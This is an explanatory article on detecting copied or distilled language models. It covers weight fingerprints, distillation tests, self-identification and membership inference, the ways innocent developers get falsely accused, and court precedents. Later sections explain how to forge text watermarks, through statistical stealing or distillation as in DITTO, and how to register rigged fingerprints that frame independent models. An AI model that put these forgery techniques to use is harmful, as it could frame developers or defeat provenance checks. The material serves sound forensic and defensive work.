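The accuser's identity is unclear. The paper lists six authors, but the TMTPost article describes a single unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though an archived copy remained. Neither fact shows whether the calculation was right, but anyone with both sets of weights can repeat it.

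The main weakness is that unrelated models can also get high scores. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) tested the statistic on independently trained models and on models of different sizes from the same series, and the two groups' scores overlapped substantially. Models that shared a base did get high scores, so a high score is consistent with copying but does not prove it.

*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* compared Idefics2-8B with Pixtral-12B, two models that read images as well as text. Their language components are Mistral models with 7 and 12 billion weights, yet the pair scored 0.995, higher than Pangu and Qwen did. A company's training habits may therefore leave much the same curve in models it trained separately. A rival that followed a published recipe might also end up with a similar curve.

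The original comparison was also too small to establish a low false-positive rate. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and each model appears in 11 of them, so the pairs aren't independent. Each correlation depends on only a few dozen layers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the top of the model will be highly correlated even if nobody copied anything.

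The statistic still detected 79 per cent of modified copies in the multimodal study, at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Chen, Shang and Liu's own method uses almost the same quantity, since the "spectral energy" of a table of weights is proportional to its standard deviation when the weights average about zero. The main difference is that their method includes the feed-forward layers, which improves the separation. The correlation of 0.927 was a good reason to examine Pangu more closely, but it does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Comparing individual weights, as in the test that confirmed Miqu's descent from Llama 2, would provide much stronger evidence wherever the two models have tables of the same shape.

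### Models built from shared parts

Models that read images raise a further problem, because developers often build them around the same open language model. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B come from different developers, but both contain Qwen3-8B. The weight statistic gives them a score of 0.997, which accurately reflects the language model they share but is misleading as a comparison of the full models.

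The multimodal study's own white-box method, AttnPrint, measures how strongly the words in a prompt draw on different parts of the image. It smooths out small fluctuations, calculates how strong the remaining pattern is in each layer and compares the results for the two models. That pair scored only 0.65. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, AttnPrint detected 96 per cent of modified copies, compared with 68 per cent for REEF.

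None of the older white-box methods detected distillation. For 64 distilled students, the AUC was 0.51 for REEF and 0.50 for the weight statistic. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen guilty model scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Recognising a copy from single tokens

If the suspect is available only through an API, an investigator can still check whether it is a relabelled copy of a known model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that uses only the first token of each answer. The investigator asks the same questions many times, records how often each first token appears, and measures the distance between these frequencies and those of known models.

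The researchers tested 165 models on commercial services. They compared each model with itself, using separate halves of the data, and with every other model, which gave 27,060 comparisons between different models. At the threshold where the rates of false matches and missed matches were equal, both were 7.3 per cent, so an average model would match about 12 of the other 164, some of them related to it.

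A very close match is much stronger evidence. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, almost the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two samples from the same model. Because Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, the match is evidence of Palmyra X5's origin, not of theft. But heavy further training can hide such a relationship. Another Nemotron model, which Nvidia documents as a descendant of Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

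### Comparing a student with its earlier version

Finding a distilled student is harder because it shares only some of its teacher's behavior. In July 2026, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* proposed comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. If the newer version has become much better at predicting one teacher's answers in particular, its developer probably trained it on those answers.

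The investigator first collects answers from several candidate teachers to the same public questions. The suspect and its earlier version, called the reference, then each assign a probability to every token of those answers. The score for a teacher is

score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(suspect),

where ℓ is the average surprise per token (the negative logarithm of its probability). Suppose teacher A's answers have an average surprise of 1.2 for the reference and 0.9 for the suspect, and teacher B's have 1.1 and 1.0. Teacher A scores 0.3 and teacher B scores 0.1. The suspect is still less surprised by A's answers than by B's, but the improvement matters more than the final level, since some teachers simply write more predictable text. The paper calls its access black-box, but the investigator needs the suspect's token probabilities, which makes it grey-box in the terms used here. The teachers only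 have to supply text.

The researchers distilled 24 small students from three teachers, using about 1,000 examples for each, and kept the 19 that improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. The signal appeared after training on only 32 of the teacher's answers. From ten candidates, the method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven public models.

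These results depend on seeing the teacher's reasoning. The method failed on all seven models when it had only DeepSeek-R1's final answers. This is a serious limitation when a provider hides its model's reasoning, although a provider investigating a suspected theft would have its own records of that reasoning. When the teacher had followed a specialised prompt that changed its style, the method found the right teacher for only two of four students. Showing each teacher a few examples of the student's writing raised this to three.

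Choosing the best candidate doesn't show that any of them was the teacher, so the researchers added a detection test based on the margin between the two highest average scores (0.2 in the example above). They set a threshold for this margin using students whose teachers they knew. They accuse a teacher only if the margin is significantly above the threshold on two separate sets of about 200 questions and both sets point to the same teacher. They also multiply the p-value by the number of other candidates, because a longer list makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

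The researchers then measured how often the test named a teacher wrongly after they had removed the true one from the list.

| Students tested | What was new to the detector | True teacher detected when listed | False accusations when it was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 distilled by the researchers | The student | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| 19 distilled by the researchers | The teacher | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
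| 7 public students of DeepSeek-R1 | The student | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The detector identified only one of seven students of Llama 3.3-70B, which did not write out its reasoning, but every student of the two teachers that did. The five false accusations happened because some teachers leave a much stronger signal than others, so a threshold set for one may be far too low for another. In a real case, the suspected teacher may well be new to the detector, and a false accusation rate of about one in four would be unacceptable.

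Even the 0 out of 19 result is compatible with a true rate as high as 15 per cent. Every student in these tests had also learned from some teacher, so the tests don't show how often the method would accuse a model whose developer had used no teacher.

The researchers applied the method to three models of disputed origin. Alibaba's QwQ-32B had moved strongly towards DeepSeek-R1 since its preview version. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between the preview and the final model, so the dates fit. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The reference in that test was an older, much smaller DeepSeek model, so the comparison covers every change between the two. OpenAI's GPT-OSS had no suitable earlier version, and the researchers used GPT-2 XL mainly to show what happens without one. They call all three results preliminary. One of the six authors works at OpenAI,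 which has an interest in whether DeepSeek distilled o1.

The paper also describes a clue specific to o1 and o3, which use characters outside the basic set of letters and symbols more often than most models do. The investigator gives the suspect model o1's answers, once with these characters and once with plain codes in their place, then measures how much less predictable the second version is to the suspect model. Four students of o1 had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073. Nine models that probably hadn't learned from o1 had gaps of 0.037 or less, but three of these were statistically significant. The investigator therefore has to consider the size of the gap as well as its p-value before making an accusation.

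### Training control models for a single teacher

Chen and Du test whether a suspect was distilled from one named teacher, instead of choosing the likely teacher from a list. Their 50 distilled and 50 independent control models, which they call shadow models, show how students with and without access to the teacher normally behave, so the test doesn't need an earlier version of the suspect.

Each shadow model trained on a random half of the 500 questions. For every question, the investigator measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and fits one bell curve to the distilled group and another to the independent group. The evidence from question i is a log-likelihood ratio:

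λᵢ = log(height of the distilled curve at the suspect's value / height of the independent curve at the suspect's value).

Suppose the distilled models have an average log-probability per token of −0.8, the independent ones have an average of −1.0, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. A suspect at −0.85 gives

λ = (0.15² − 0.05²) / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.25.

The value is only about 1.3 times as likely for a distilled model as for an independent one, which is almost no evidence on its own. But 500 questions with the same result would add up to 125. Adding the values treats the questions as independent, which they may not be. The p-value doesn't rely on that assumption, because the investigator gets it by ranking the suspect's total among the independent models' totals.

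The test worked equally well with a simpler measure, the share of positions at which the suspect's most likely next token matched the teacher's. An investigator could use this measure without access to probabilities if the API lets them supply the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it.

Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. This lowered the scores, especially when a different model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged every suspect at a 5 per cent threshold. These tests used only 20 shadow models in each group, so the lowest possible p-value was about 0.05. The suspects trained on paraphrases scored between the two groups. Training the distilled shadow models on paraphrases as well restored a clear separation.

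This method may be too expensive to use on a leading model. The shadow models had 3 billion weights, and most investigators could not afford to train 100 versions of a model hundreds of times larger. Chen and Du have also not yet tested a suspect whose training recipe or questions differ from those of the shadow models.

### Asking the teacher to judge the student

DistillTrace, the black-box method in the multimodal study, reverses the comparison. The suspect model generates the answers, and the teacher's owner measures the probability the teacher assigns to them. The investigator needs only text from the suspect, so the method suits a provider that has full access to its own model but cannot inspect its rival's.

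Most models give the same probable answer to an easy question, so the investigator also collects answers from four unrelated reference models. For each question, the investigator subtracts the teacher's average confidence in the reference answers from its confidence in the suspect's answer, then uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether these differences tend to be positive.

DistillTrace was tested on 64 students, one for each combination of four small models, four teachers and four kinds of task. With 200 questions, it had an AUC of 0.85. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it detected 21 of the 64 students, or 33 per cent. The detection rate fell to 12 per cent when the suspect had a different system prompt and 10 per cent when its sampling settings changed. Any host can make both changes, so a negative result is weak evidence that a model was not distilled from the teacher.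 But the 200 questions cost less than a dollar, so DistillTrace could be useful for deciding which models deserve a more expensive test.

### Finding questions the student has seen

Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, test whether a particular question was in the distillation data. They found that a student assigns unusually high probabilities to the tokens it generates when it answers a question it was trained on. Their score is the average amount by which the probabilities of the first 300 tokens in the student's answer fall below a set level, with tokens above that level counted as zero. If the level were 0.95, tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.45 would have shortfalls of 0, 0.05 and 0.50. A low average suggests that the student was trained on the question.

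For a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on S1, a small collection of difficult reasoning problems, the AUC was 0.918. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method detected 47 per cent of the questions the model had been trained on. The method is designed to find test questions that have leaked into training data, but a provider could apply it to its logged prompts. Out of 1,000 logged prompts, it should flag about 470 if the suspect was trained on all of them and about ten if it was trained on none.

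For this comparison to be fair, the provider needs similar questions that the suspect has not seen. Zhang, Choi and colleagues took their seen and unseen questions from the same collection, but prompts from a provider's log could be easier than its control questions. Many developers also use the same public problem sets, so a match on prompts that the suspected distiller wrote itself would be much more informative than a match on well-known mathematics problems.

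### What a model says about itself

A model sometimes identifies itself as another company's product. It can learn this from a teacher model's answers, or from web pages that quote chatbots. A distiller can remove the teacher's name from the training data with a simple search, so a model that names its real maker may still have been distilled.

If investigators use this clue at all, they should repeat the question many times, in several languages and without a system prompt, since the prompt may tell the model what to call itself. One screenshot of a wrong answer doesn't show how often the model gives that answer. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, from a company that offers access to many models, scores models' self-identification by language. Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini scored 97 per cent in traditional Chinese and 100 per cent in German, and several models scored 100 per cent in every language. Others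 often declined to name a maker.

### Matching the writing style

Style matching uses many small habits of wording instead of one name. In 2025 the AI-text detection company Copyleaks reported that its classifiers had identified about three-quarters of the texts it collected from DeepSeek-R1 as the work of OpenAI's models. This is evidence of a resemblance, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek collected answers from OpenAI's API. We also can't infer how often a classifier will misjudge a new model from its accuracy on the models it was trained on.

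Tests with known teachers suggest that text similarity is an unreliable way to identify a model's teacher, because its accuracy varies widely from one teacher to another. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, a measure of shared word sequences correctly identified the teacher of every student of Llama 3.3-70B. It was right a third of the time for students of Qwen3-8B and always wrong for students of GPT-OSS-120B. Random guessing among the four candidates would have been right a quarter of the time.

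A model can also give very similar answers each time it is asked the same question. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity between a model's repeated answers to an open-ended question, on a scale that goes up to 1. For Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 74 per cent of the scores were above 0.8, compared with 24 per cent for a much smaller model in the same series. An investigator should use many different questions, because 100 answers to one question may reveal little more about a model's style than a single answer. The comparison should also include several innocent models of about the same size and age as the suspect, because a resemblance to the teacher is weak evidence if the innocent models all share it.

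### When the true teacher is missing from the list

An investigator can compare a suspect only with models they think of and can access. If the suspect's developer trained it on answers from a model outside that group, a test that always selects the closest candidate will select the wrong one. The same problem arises if one model wrote the training text and another rewrote it, and *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* does not establish which of the two its method would identify.

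| Method | What happens if the true source is missing |
|---|---|
| REEF | Scores should stay low, unless the list includes a relative of the true source, such as another model fine-tuned from it. A ranking still puts some model first. |
| Spread of the weights | As with REEF, but a separately trained model may also score high. |
| AttnPrint | Scores should stay low unless a relative is listed. |
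| Single-token comparison | The closest model may be a relative or a chance match. A strict threshold allows the investigator to name nobody. |
| Reference-based identification | It always names one of the candidates, so the answer is always wrong. |
| Reference-based detection | It can name nobody, but it often makes false accusations if the threshold comes from different kinds of teacher. |
| Shadow models | There is no list, only one named teacher. A student of a different teacher belongs to neither control group, and Chen and Du did not test what would happen. |
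| DistillTrace | It also tests one teacher at a time. A student of a similar teacher could score higher than the reference models and look guilty. |
| Detection of distillation data | The method never names a teacher. A positive result suggests only that the suspect trained on the question. |
| Self-identification | There is no list, and the model may name a company whose answers its developer never collected. |
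| Style matching | A classifier that must choose will pick the most similar model it knows. One that can answer "none of these" may avoid the mistake. |

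## How an innocent developer can be accused

A test can correctly identify the teacher model and still implicate an innocent developer. The developer of the suspect model may have obtained the teacher's weights or outputs lawfully, or without knowing where they came from. An investigator may choose unsuitable controls, or run so many tests that one comes out positive by chance. A dishonest accuser can also rig the evidence.

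### A shared parent model

If two companies fine-tune the same open-weight model, a comparison of their weights will correctly show a common origin, and either company could mistake this for theft of its own work. An investigator who has all three models can subtract the original model's weights from each company's version, which leaves only the changes that company made.

Suppose the accuser changed four of the parent's weights by 2, −1, 1 and −2. In a stolen copy with a little more training, the changes might be 2.1, −0.9, 1.2 and −2.1. If the suspect's changes were instead 1, 2, −1 and −0.5, they would have no correlation with the accuser's, which would suggest that the suspect's developer started from the parent and worked separately. Real cases are less clear because similar training changes the weights in similar ways, as Chang and colleagues found with student models trained on the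 same mathematics problems. The investigator should therefore also look at other public models fine-tuned from the same parent for the same purpose.

Shared code can cause the same confusion. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists the case of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI. A developer pointed out that 01.AI had used the architecture of Meta's Llama, renamed two tensors (named tables of weights), and given Llama no credit. Like the Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's Pangu code, this is evidence that a company reused a design, not that it copied the trained weights.

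### AI-written text on the web

Developers collect training text from the web, which now contains many chatbot answers, so a model can pick up another model's phrases, and even its name, without its developer ever having used that model.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a 2026 LessWrong post, measured how often OLMo-3-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, identifies itself as another model. OLMo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,000 human-written answers, after removing any that mentioned AI models or companies. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself GPT in 45.5 per cent of its replies.

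The researchers then repeated the training with answers from other models, again without names. GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies that named GPT to 70.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's answers raised the share that named Claude to 52.8 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent after training on human answers. Most of the effect came from the writing style. When the researchers rewrote Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English, the effect almost disappeared in two of the three models tested.

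These figures give a rough idea of how strong a name is as evidence. A reply that named GPT was only about 1.5 times as likely to come from GPT-4o's student as from the model trained on human answers. A reply that named Claude was about 19 times as likely to come from Sonnet 4's student. The ratio for Claude will probably shrink as more of Claude's writing reaches the web. The experiment was also small, with one training run for each set of answers.

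US models sometimes claim to be Chinese ones. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a 2026 test of 102 models in English and Chinese, in which 38 named another model at least once. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another when asked in Chinese. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, and models from the US companies Arcee and Prime Intellect named DeepSeek. Li and colleagues report that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese.

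A model that identifies itself by another model's name was not necessarily distilled from it. Anthropic's Claude has called itself DeepSeek, and a Google model has identified itself as Baidu's, but contamination is a more likely explanation than distillation in both cases. Arcee and Prime Intellect may have built on DeepSeek's open-weight models, in which case their models' use of the DeepSeek name would be a result of lawful reuse. The same caution applies to Chinese models. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* says that reports of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 calling themselves Claude suggest distillation, contamination or both.

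These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Li and colleagues found that seven of 27 models misnamed themselves, and blamed hallucination because the models' answers were otherwise quite different from those of the models they named. That comparison can rule out a relabelled copy, but a distilled student's answers may also differ a good deal from its teacher's. In one of their examples, Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, sent a user to OpenAI's developer pages. iFlytek said it had trained on common datasets containing such links, which is plausible, but a company that had distilled an OpenAI model could give the same explanation.

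A model that names itself correctly doesn't clear its developer either. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity inside puzzles, stories and pictures. Kimi K2.5 plainly stated a wrong identity in 61 per cent of conversations, but its successor K2.6 did so in 11 per cent. Between two versions of Qwen, the rate fell from 74 to 14 per cent. The developers may have trained the newer models to give the right name.

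The best safeguard against contamination is to test innocent models of about the same age, since they will have learned from similar web text. Investigators should also query the developer's own service or run the model's weights themselves. The 102-model test left out another 25 models because every available host added hidden instructions, which could have changed what the models called themselves.

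### Datasets that somebody else made

A dataset built from the teacher's answers can leave a much stronger trace in a model than ordinary web text does. A data company might sell answers as expert-written when its freelancers had copied them from Claude, or a volunteer might publish a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) notes that public collections of both models' answers exist. A developer who trains on such a dataset may never have used the teacher's API, but the resulting model can have the same watermark and habits as a distiller's.

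How often this leads to a false accusation depends on how much marked text the test needs. A few marked web pages would probably not trigger Chang and colleagues' black-box test, but a dataset written entirely by the teacher could. A more sensitive test, such as Sander and colleagues' grey-box one, flags more distillers who mix the teacher's text with other data, but it also flags more developers who unknowingly bought a little marked text.

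Developers can protect themselves by keeping contracts, delivery dates and hashes of the datasets they use. If a developer blames a particular dataset, the investigator can train a small model on it and run the same test. A positive result would show that the dataset could explain the evidence, but it would not rule out other sources. A canary sent to only one account is more informative, because it should not appear in somebody else's dataset unless whoever compiled the dataset had used that account.

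### Students of students

A developer can also train on a teacher model's output indirectly. Suppose company B distils Claude and publishes its model, and company C trains on the answers of B's model. C's model may resemble Claude although C never used Claude and had no reason to suspect B. Watermarks can spread the same way. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model trained on watermarked text absorbed enough of the watermark for an attacker to extract it. A third model trained on the student's text could therefore pick up some of the watermark, though probably in a weaker form.

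The investigator should include known students of the teacher among the candidates. If C's model is closer to B's than to Claude, B's model is the likelier direct source. Release dates can help, because C can't have trained on B's answers before B's model existed. The provider's logs matter even more. If they contain no sign of C, the provider has little evidence that C collected the answers itself, although C's model may still have learned from Claude's text.

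### Choosing the wrong null hypothesis

All these developers are innocent of extraction, but a statistical test may still flag their models. If a developer unknowingly bought marked text and trained on it, the model would fail Chang and colleagues' watermark test for the same reason a distiller's would. A judge or journalist could then take the phrase "distilled from the teacher" to imply deliberate extraction.

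Chen and Du compare the suspect model with innocent models that learned from reference answers. None of these controls represents a developer who lawfully trained on another model's reasoning, who would also be innocent. Adding models trained this way to the innocent group would make the test fairer and probably less sensitive. An investigator should write the accusation as a full sentence, such as "this company collected our answers and trained on them", and check that the controls include models whose developers did everything the suspect's developer did except what the accusation describes.

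### Why membership tests can't prove training

A provider with good logs might try to show that a suspect trained on particular answers. Such tests, called membership inference, usually check whether a model assigns a text unusually high probability. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these tests cannot support an accusation against a large commercial model.

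They argue that the false-positive rate depends on how the suspect model would have behaved if its developer had left out the disputed text but changed nothing else. Outsiders can't train a model this way because they don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and training would cost too much. Instead, they have to compare the disputed text with other texts, which may differ from it for reasons unrelated to training.

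An investigator might use articles published after the suspect model's training ended for comparison, since the model can't have been trained on them. But those articles mention new events, which makes them less predictable than older ones. Choosing articles from just before and just after the cut-off reduces this difference, but the test then covers only a narrow period and depends on the developer's stated cut-off date being accurate.

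Unpublished alternatives have a subtler problem, because the published version can spread beyond its source. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had never seen the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use that name. A teacher's answer can spread in the same way if a customer posts it and others quote it.

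Near-copies also cause false alarms. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that the tests often flag texts or images that merely resemble something in the training data. This is a serious problem for API answers, because a model may give thousands of customers nearly the same reply.

Randomly drawn canaries avoid the need to know how the suspect would otherwise have behaved, because the odds depend only on the owner's draw, as with Carlini and colleagues' planted number. If the owner draws one item from N alternatives and counts a rank of k or better as a match, the false-positive rate is at most

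k/N.

The draw must be uniform, and the suspect's training data must not depend on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding a meaningless string in a web page's code, where people are unlikely to quote it. A random watermark key works for the same reason. They also accept evidence that a model reproduces a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

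A provider could apply the same idea to its ordinary answers. For each suspicious prompt, it would generate two replies, send one chosen by a coin toss and keep the other secret. A model that was never trained on these replies should assign the sent one a higher probability about half the time. If a suspect model does so in 550 of 1,000 independent pairs, the p-value is about 0.0009. The method needs no innocent control models, but it doubles the computation needed to answer these prompts, and it shows only that the replies reached the suspect model, perhaps through somebody else's dataset.

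### What a positive result is worth

Even a sound test has to be combined with the other evidence. Let π be the probability of guilt before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. After a positive result, the probability of guilt is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In their tests with the shortest watermark context, Chang and colleagues detected 79 per cent of students at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If the other evidence puts the probability of guilt at 10 per cent, a positive result raises it to

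0.1 × 0.79 / (0.1 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.001),

or 98.9 per cent. If contamination makes the real false-positive rate 5 per cent, the same result gives only 64 per cent, so more than a third of such accusations would be wrong.

A false-positive rate of 5 per cent is plausible. It would arise if about 6 per cent of innocent developers had used a dataset written by the teacher and the test flagged their models as often as it flags a distiller's. Repeating the test with new questions wouldn't help much, because those models would probably test positive again. Evidence of a different kind would help more. If the provider's logs linked the developer to a large extraction campaign and raised the starting probability to 50 per cent, a positive result would raise it to 94 per cent, even with the 5 per cent false-positive rate.

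A negative result is less informative. From an even starting probability, a negative result at the 0.1 per cent rate leaves

0.5 × 0.21 / (0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.999),

or a 17 per cent chance of guilt. With the longest context, where the test detected only 45 per cent of students, the chance is still 36 per cent. If the developer has trained the model further on unmarked text, the test may detect almost nothing and the probability will hardly move from 50 per cent.

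### Testing many suspects and reporting one

An investigator who tests 200 innocent models at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent has an

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰,

or 18 per cent, chance of at least one false hit, if the tests are independent. An announcement that mentions only the hit would describe it as a one-in-a-thousand result.

An investigator can easily run 200 tests without noticing, since comparing ten suspects with five possible teachers on four sets of questions takes that many. The investigator should write down all the planned comparisons in advance and publish every result. Dividing the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests gives a safe threshold for each one, even if the tests are related. To keep the chance of any false hit across 200 tests to 1 per cent or less, a result should count as a hit only if its p-value is 0.00005 or less.

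Some methods can't easily produce a p-value that low. Chang and colleagues' ranking would need 19,999 decoy keys instead of 999, and at 27 minutes per key, preparing them all would take about 9,000 hours on one graphics processor. It takes less computing to treat the first match as a lead and follow it up with evidence held in reserve, such as a second canary drawn independently of the first. If an innocent model has a one in 1,000 chance of matching each canary, its chance of matching both is one in a million.

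### Rigged fingerprints

A dated commitment stops an accuser from choosing a fingerprint to fit an existing suspect model. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a fraud that such a commitment doesn't prevent, in which the accuser registers a rigged list before the suspect model exists.

Researchers have shown that an accuser can make an independently built image classifier look stolen. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and the same picture often fools other classifiers that learned the same task separately. The accuser trains a model, alters 100 pictures until that model and several independent ones mislabel them, and registers the pictures and their wrong labels as a fingerprint. Later models built for the same task are likely to make the same mistakes, so they seem to carry the fingerprint. Altering the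 pictures took less than 20 minutes on one processor, not counting the time to train the models.

The fraud succeeded against all six ownership tests the researchers tried, with the threshold set midway between the typical scores of independent models and real copies. It also worked on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition, whose design and training data they didn't know. Rekognition gave the "secret" label to 68 per cent of the pictures in five of the tests, which was above the strictest threshold for any of them. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports the same weakness in three other methods. After the attack, independent models looked about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so.

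These experiments don't show how well the fraud would work on language models, but the risk is similar. An accuser could register questions to which most models happen to give the same strange answer. Chain and Hash makes this harder because a hash selects the answers, but the accuser can still try many sets of questions. By the earlier worst-case calculation, about 7 in 10,000 sets would match an ordinary model on two of ten answers. An accuser who tried a few thousand sets on public models could register one that already matched and hope that later models would answer the same way.

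Liu, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the judge test the fingerprint on independent models and reject the claim if it identifies all of them as stolen. The judge can train these models if the claim concerns an image classifier, but would have to use existing public models if it concerns a large language model. The judge should keep the choice of models secret and limit the number of claims each accuser can make, because an accuser could use repeated claims to learn how to pass the check.

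Alternatively, the judge can choose the secret prompts. With Chain and Hash, the owner could commit to the questions first and then receive a random number from the judge to include in the hash, so the owner could no longer search for a convenient set. This has to happen before the owner trains the fingerprint into the model, so the judge would be involved with every protected model, even if nobody ever disputed its ownership.

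### Forged watermarks

Somebody who doesn't know a watermark's key can still imitate its pattern. Jovanović and colleagues collected answers from a marked model and compared how often each word followed a short context in those answers and in unmarked text. If "glad" follows "she felt" three times as often in the marked answers, it is probably on the green list, the set of words the watermark favours in that context. The attacker then makes another model favour such words. The answers needed to learn the pattern cost less than $50 at January 2024 prices, and the detector accepted more than 80 per cent of the forged texts as watermarked.

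DITTO does this through distillation. The attacker trains a student on the watermarked answers and compares its next-token scores before and after training. Averaging over many texts cancels out most of what the student learned about particular subjects and leaves an estimate of the watermark, which the attacker adds to another model's scores. An and colleagues found that they could make the forged watermark much stronger without noticeably harming the text.

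Both studies forged the watermark in individual texts. An innocent developer could be accused if a forger published a large dataset of such texts and the developer trained on it, since the model might then show a preference for the teacher's key without having learned from any of the teacher's text. Jovanović and colleagues also warn that forgery could incriminate a particular customer if the watermark identifies who received an answer. A dishonest provider could incriminate a rival without forgery by publishing real watermarked text under another name and waiting for the rival to use it.

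A guilty developer can also claim that the watermark was forged, so an investigator needs evidence that a forger couldn't have produced. A forger can copy the watermark's statistical pattern but doesn't know the exact replies that the provider sent to a suspected account. The coin-toss test described above relies on those replies rather than on the watermark. Some newer watermarks are also harder to forge. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) reports that forgeries of its watermark were less convincing than forgeries of an ordinary green-list watermark, and that its watermark survived paraphrasing better.

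### A checklist for judging an accusation

1. Decide which evidence supports extraction, which supports training and which identifies the organisation responsible. Strong evidence for one doesn't make up for a lack of evidence for another.
2. Find out exactly what the test counts as innocent. Check whether that includes a developer who used the same parent model, AI-written web pages, a purchased dataset or another student's answers.
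3. Check when the accuser chose the keys, canaries, prompts and threshold, and whether an outsider can confirm the date. For a fingerprint or canary, also find out who made the random draw.
4. Try any fingerprint on unrelated public models that the accuser did not select.
5. Count the innocent controls and compare their age, size and training with the suspect's. If none of n independent controls gave a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 3/n.
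6. Get the full list of models, teachers, versions and question sets that the accuser tested, including those with negative results.
7. Repeat the test on the weights or the developer's own service, since a reseller may have changed the instructions or supplied a different model.
8. Compare the dates. The teacher's answers must have existed before the suspect finished training.
9. Give the developer a chance to name its parent models and data suppliers, and test those explanations where possible.
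10. Recalculate the probability of guilt with a false-positive rate that allows for contamination. Don't multiply the results of two tests that the same dataset could have set off.
11. Give a negative result little weight unless the test has worked on students that somebody had paraphrased, diluted or trained further.
12. Disregard what the model calls itself, unless suitable controls show that innocent models rarely use that name.

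## Using the results in court

A claimant must prove both that the defendant copied something and that the copying was unlawful. Fingerprints, watermarks and canaries help mainly to prove the copying. In a US civil case, the claimant must show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A 64 per cent probability, like the one calculated earlier for a watermark test affected by contamination, might just be enough to establish copying in a civil case, but could not support a conviction.

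As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a planted fingerprint or watermark proves that somebody copied a language model. The closest precedents involve a telephone directory, song lyrics and a cartoon filter.

### Traps that worked in cases that failed

Rural Telephone Service, a Kansas telephone company, put fictitious entries in its directory to detect copying. Feist Publications then produced a directory for a larger area. Of its 46,878 listings, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, and four of those were fictitious. The US Supreme Court nevertheless ruled for Feist in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Copyright protects original expression, and the court found nothing original in an alphabetical list of names, towns and telephone numbers.

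Techdirt's *Judge Tosses Out Genius' Laughable Lawsuit Against Google Over Licensed Lyric Copying* describes a similar trap set by the lyrics website Genius, which mixed curly and straight apostrophes in its transcriptions. Genius said this watermark showed that Google was displaying lyrics from its site. But it didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of contract, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, according to Loeb & Loeb's *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022). In March 2022, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that federal copyright law overrode the state-law claims because they were really complaints about copying.

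The judges didn't have to decide whether the watermark proved copying, because a court considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the alleged facts are true. Techdirt thought the evidence didn't show that Google had copied from Genius, and doubted that copying would have been illegal.

A provider that sues a distiller for copying its answers in breach of contract could lose if the court finds that the claim is too close to a copyright claim. Justia's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Verdict for Google* explains that Genius needed an "extra element" to distinguish its unfair competition claim from a copyright claim. For a provider, that element might be a customer's promise not to train a competing model, or the use of a false identity. The Genius decision doesn't bind later courts because the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit issued it as a summary order.

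| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
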